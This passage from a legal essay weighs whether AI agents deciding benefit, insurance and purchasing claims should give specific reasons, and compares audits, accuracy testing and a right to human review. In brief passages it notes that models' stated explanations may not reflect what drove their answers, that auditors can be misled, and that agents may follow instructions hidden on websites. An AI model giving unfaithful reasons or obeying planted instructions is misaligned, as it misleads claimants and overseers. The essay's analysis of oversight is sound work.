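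The rule against late reasons has less force here. Under *Chenery*, a judge may not make a decision that belongs to an agency, but a judge hearing an ordinary contract claim can decide whether the policy covers the flood. The insurer should still not be able to change its reason at no cost. If it switches from the gradual leak to a missed premium after the policyholder has bought the report, it should at least pay for the report.

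American law on employers' health plans comes closer to the administrative model. A plan must give specific reasons for denying a claim. If the plan's terms give its administrator discretion, courts generally defer to the administrator's decision and review it mainly on the administrator's own record. So a private body with discretion like an official's already has some of an official's duties.

A purchasing agent that orders pumps is different, because the suppliers it passes over had no claim to the sale. Its employer may want to check that it did not follow instructions a seller had hidden on a website, but a good log and the right to question the agent would usually be enough. The losing suppliers have a stronger case if the buyer dominates the market. If a farm sells nearly all its milk to one supermarket, a supermarket agent that can drop the farm has as much power over the farmer as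 many officials do.

So the second premise holds when an agent can seriously harm someone who has a claim to fair treatment and cannot easily go elsewhere. This covers most benefit claims and many insurance claims, but very few orders for pumps.

### Can an AI agent meet the standard?

Arvind Salem argues in *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that scholars of arbitrary-and-capricious review have assumed a human decision-maker, and that AI may exceed the doctrine's limits. Under *State Farm*, an agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. But an agency that buys a model often cannot inspect the training data, which may include racist posts from internet forums. Salem thinks an agency using such a model would in some respect be considering race. Amazon abandoned a recruitment model that had penalised CVs containing the word "women's"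 because the company could not guarantee the model was free of bias.

Officials can also hide an improper reason behind a lawful one, and courts deal with this by reviewing procedures instead of trying to determine what officials were thinking. Salem argues that courts accept this compromise because government has to rely on imperfect people, whereas it can avoid using AI. Officials swear an oath, and whistleblower protection and freedom-of-information laws encourage them to be candid. In Salem's view, none of these safeguards applies to AI.

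Coglianese and Lehr (2019) argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that existing law can accommodate algorithms. Courts do not look inside administrators' minds, so they should not need to look inside a model either. In most cases, an agency would have to show that it built the system for a lawful purpose, that tests confirm the system works, and that officials use it as intended. Coglianese and Lehr compare this to penalising a business for storing food at the wrong temperature, where the government needs to show that the inspector's thermometer was accurate and that the inspector used it properly.

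The main example is *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011). A federal agency had listed the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered after running a population model more than ten thousand times. The version it considered most realistic gave a 26 per cent risk of extinction within 100 years. Alaska objected that the agency had picked one version out of many. The judge did not ask why the model performed well, and upheld the listing because the agency had tested the model, independent scientists had reviewed it, and Alaska had suggested nothing better.

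That approach suits forecasts about a whole population, where no individual has made an argument that the agency must answer. It suits the woman's case less well. A thermometer can be checked against a second one, but the agent had to weigh her word against a year of bank statements. Coglianese and Lehr would give her the data the office holds about her, the system's error rate in tests, and confirmation that the software ran correctly. She could have all three and still not know whether the agent had considered what she said about her sister. These disclosures might meet the constitutional minimum for a fair procedure, but they would not satisfy *Porter* or *Vavilov*.

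Salem's point about training data would also count against human officials. They have read racist remarks too, and courts do not treat that as relying on race. The test is whether race changes the result, and an office can check its agent for that without seeing the training data. Freedom-of-information laws can also cover an office's records of how it uses AI. Salem's stronger point is that government chooses to use AI. That justifies demanding more proof from an office that makes this choice, but not concluding that no proof would be enough.

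Even if every test came out well, another objection would remain. According to Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, the law professor Bridget Dooling argues that AI-drafted justifications for regulations cannot be lawful, because the official in charge has a duty to do the reasoning. Dooling's *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* also warns that a phrase like "human in the loop" can mislead. The objection is persuasive for a choice such as how many illnesses justify the cost of a stricter ozone limit, because a democracy should want an accountable person to think that through. It is much weaker for the arithmetic of a savings limit. The symposium's contributors disagreed on whether using AI is itself a legal problem.

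An AI agent can give specific, timely reasons and tie them to the record. But it cannot guarantee that these are its real reasons, because models' explanations often leave out what drove their answers. The office using the agent has to test whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

### Auditing the system instead

Caputo wants courts to move away from judging explanations of AI-assisted decisions. He argues that making agencies translate a model's outputs into conventional reasons invites post hoc rationalization. Such explanations show only that an agency "can tell a good story about the system's outputs", not that the system works.

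His alternative is "deference to audit". The agency would compile the Dossier and test the system, including by trying to make it fail. If an independent auditor confirmed that the agency had met set standards, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A judge would be more sceptical of an agency that skipped these steps.

A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed, but not just by asserting that nobody can trust AI. The auditors would include units inside each agency, the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal agencies for Congress) and inspectors general. A central body would review the systems with the greatest impact. Caputo admits that internal auditors may lack independence or share their colleagues' blind spots.

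An audit can find faults that no single refusal letter would reveal, such as a high rate of wrong refusals among people who send photographs of their bank statements. Caputo is also right that a court learns little about a system from reading one well-written letter it produced.

But an audit cannot show whether the agent was right about the woman. Suppose the agent refuses 10,000 claims and an audit finds that 200 of the refusals, or 2 per cent, were wrong. Of the 10,000, 300 depended on who owned some money, and the agent got 90 of those wrong, an error rate of 30 per cent for people in her position. A careful auditor would report that figure, and Caputo wants agencies to break down their results in this way, but she would still not know whether she was one of the 90.

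Agencies can mislead auditors too. Staff can choose easy test cases or describe a known weakness as an acceptable limitation. An appeal is a useful check on the audit when the applicant knows what was in her file, such as her sister's letter, but she can appeal only if the office tells her why it refused her.

In the same article, Caputo still recommends that AI systems write individual explanations for people whose claims have failed, because these explanations help claimants spot mistakes and focus appeals on the real dispute. He would check each explanation's citations against the record and test its claims on similar cases. Courts could therefore use audits to review the system and reasons to review the individual decision.

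### Testing results, or asking for a human

Another alternative is to ignore explanations and count how often the system is right. This works well when nobody needs to dispute a particular decision. In Flint, Michigan, for example, residents needed the city to find defective water pipes much more than they needed an explanation of why it dug in each place. Huq mentions that the city had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding these pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, it went back to human judgment and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

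Counting correct results requires a way to know which results are correct. An inspector can check a pipe by digging it up, but no later event shows whether the EPA chose the right ozone limit, and an asylum applicant's account may be impossible to verify. Even for benefit claims, the office discovers many of its mistakes when people appeal. If its letters explain too little for people to appeal effectively, some mistakes are never counted and the agent looks more accurate than it is.

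A right to a human decision would let people insist that a person decide or review their case. *The right to human decision* (2026) finds that governments and political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of it, including the European Union, China, Canada, the United States and the African Union.

Huq opposes such a right, although he begins with a case that seems to support it. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that the law should consider all the errors a system makes, not one memorable case. In one study, when probation officers overrode a risk assessment tool, its predictions became less accurate overall. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges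 more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences nearly doubled in some places.

He also doubts that the right people would ask for human review. People with money or education are more likely to appeal, some of them will have bad cases, and a reviewer may not be able to tell which ones. He would prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a decision from a system that has sound training data and meets common performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads him as asking for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

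*AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) objects that arguments from human error overlook the special emotional and moral considerations in deciding about people. Huq's evidence is also narrower than his conclusion, because the override studies he cites concern predictions of who will reoffend. Whether 2,000 belongs to someone's sister is a question about the past, and a reviewer who opens a letter that the agent missed has better evidence than the agent had. His worry about who appeals is partly a reason for clearer letters, which help people who cannot afford a lawyer.

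*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that the United States needs an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. A right to a human decision does not by itself provide a right to contest, because an official can also write "refused" without giving reasons. The fourth premise is therefore true only for helping one person challenge one decision. Reasons do this better than the alternatives, but audits are better at finding faults that affect thousands of people.

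### What the standard would cost

Procedure can slow a government until it does its job badly, as the three-year revision of a single air-quality number suggests. Checking one claim also uses money that could have paid another. Huq quotes Judge Henry Friendly's warning that the cost of an extra safeguard can eventually outweigh its benefit.

An agent can write letters at almost no cost, but officials' time remains expensive. Suppose the office refuses 100,000 claims a year and an official needs 20 minutes to check each one. Checking all of them would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 full-time jobs. If only 3 per cent involve disputed facts, checking those would take 1,000 hours, which one person could do. The office would have to make sure that the agent recognised disputes correctly, for instance by having someone check a random sample of the rest.

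Audits have the same problem. Caputo acknowledges that his proposal fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems they cover, because the Dossier would then just add more paperwork.

Reasons also become less informative when they take little effort to write. When a detailed justification took an official a day to write, its existence was some evidence that she had read the file. Tara Aida makes a similar point in Notice & Comment about public comments on proposed rules. The procedure treats written responses as a sign that officials have engaged with the comments, but they stop being one once a model can read, summarise and answer the comments with almost no effort from officials. Some officials may not mind if reasons become less informative. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, which discusses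 the Department of Transportation's plans, criticises the view that such justifications are "word salad".

Courts and regulators should give less weight to an explanation's length and polish and more to evidence that is hard to fake. Examples include a reference to a particular line in a bank statement, a server log showing that the agent opened the sister's letter, and a test in which removing the stated reason changes the result.

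The office should also check whether its letters discourage people who ought to appeal. Suppose appeals fall by half after it adopts better-written letters. If an independent check of a random sample finds as many wrong refusals as before, the new letters are probably persuading people with good cases not to appeal. Judging the letters by claimants' satisfaction would not reveal this.

### Matching the standard to the decision

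These arguments support a demanding standard for serious decisions and a light one for trivial ones. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, similarly propose that American courts apply more scrutiny when an agency uses AI to carry out a broad mandate, to draft or produce substantive analysis, or to regulate where people's rights or safety are at risk. The standard should also depend on how far the agent acts alone, because an official who has really considered a claim can explain the decision herself.

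For a serious decision about someone who cannot easily go elsewhere, the organisation should send specific reasons with the decision and respond to what the person disputed. It should not replace those reasons later without making a new decision. It should also save the material from the agent's run and test whether the stated reasons account for the agent's results. Courts do not normally require such testing of officials, but it is fair to require it here because the organisation chose to use an agent.

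The table shows how these duties could vary:

| What is at stake | An official decides with the agent's help | The agent decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Little, and easy to undo: sorting mail, a fishing licence | No written reasons unless someone asks | A basic log, reasons on request, and a person who can correct mistakes |
| A moderate loss that money can repair: a claim for a broken phone | Brief reasons that the official has checked | Specific reasons with every refusal, a saved run, and regular tests on samples |
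| A serious loss, or one that is hard to reverse: a basic income, a home, asylum | The official's own reasons after she has read the disputed evidence, with the agent's advice on file | Only for fixed rules and undisputed facts, with full records, an outside audit and a quick appeal to a person |

Under this scheme, an official would have to decide the woman's claim because she disputes a fact. The flooded kitchen would belong in the middle row if the repairs cost a few hundred, and in the bottom row if the man could not live in his home. A losing bidder for an ordinary order of pumps would get no explanation, and the buyer would keep a log for its own use.

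An organisation may need to involve a person even when the facts are not disputed. Pasquale points to a rule against "fettering" discretion, found in English and Australian law but not in American law, which can help people challenge an official who relies too much on technology instead of using her own judgment. An agent that applies a standard policy to every case could break this rule thousands of times without making a factual mistake. An organisation should therefore also send an official any case in which someone gives a serious reason for an exception.

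The boundaries in the table are debatable, and an organisation will be tempted to describe its decisions as less serious than they are, so someone outside it should set the categories. That person should also consider the total effect of an agent's decisions, because wrongly taking a small fee from a million people does more damage than most single refusals.

### Who would enforce it

A court can enforce the standard against a benefits office, though American judges may be reluctant to add new duties. In an essay that Notice & Comment summarises, Adam Crews warns that today's judges will look for a basis in the statute. If a lawyer relies on an old precedent to make an agency disclose its use of AI, the court might overturn the precedent. Crews would let agencies develop customs for using AI that courts could later recognise. Legislation would be safer, because customs could take years to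 develop and might be bad.

Courts that apply administrative law usually have no jurisdiction over private companies, but other bodies can do much of what those courts do. In Britain, the man with the flooded kitchen could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose final decision binds the insurer if he accepts it. The ombudsman could ask for the agent's log and disregard a ground that the insurer raised too late. A regulator could run test claims through the agent, which no single customer could afford to do. Social media users in the EU can take disputes to certified out-of-court bodies, which cannot impose a binding settlement.

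Contracts can fill some of the remaining gaps. A company that buys an agent can require its supplier to keep records and notify it of updates, and large customers can demand reasons as a condition of doing business. Individual consumers rarely have that bargaining power, so a duty to give them reasons needs to come from legislation or a regulator.

Enforcement is hardest inside the companies that build AI. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) considers letting AI systems help decide when a new model needs a full risk evaluation, where to assign the limited staff who test models for dangers, and how to divide computing power among users. He suggests requiring the systems to explain how they allocate testing staff, and having people approve very large changes. No court routinely reviews these kinds of decisions, and most of the people who could be harmed will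 never hear about them.

A company could give a safety team the power to reject a poorly explained allocation, but the team's members would still depend on the company for their jobs. An outside auditor with access to the original logs would be a stronger check, particularly if it could report to a regulator without the company's permission. Computing power also has identifiable users to protect, and Caputo raises the possibility that they may one day need enforceable rights to it. If an agent cut off a small business that depended on an AI service, the owner would need much the same as the benefit claimant: a specific reason, a record that someone else could check, and a person outside the company with the power to restore access.
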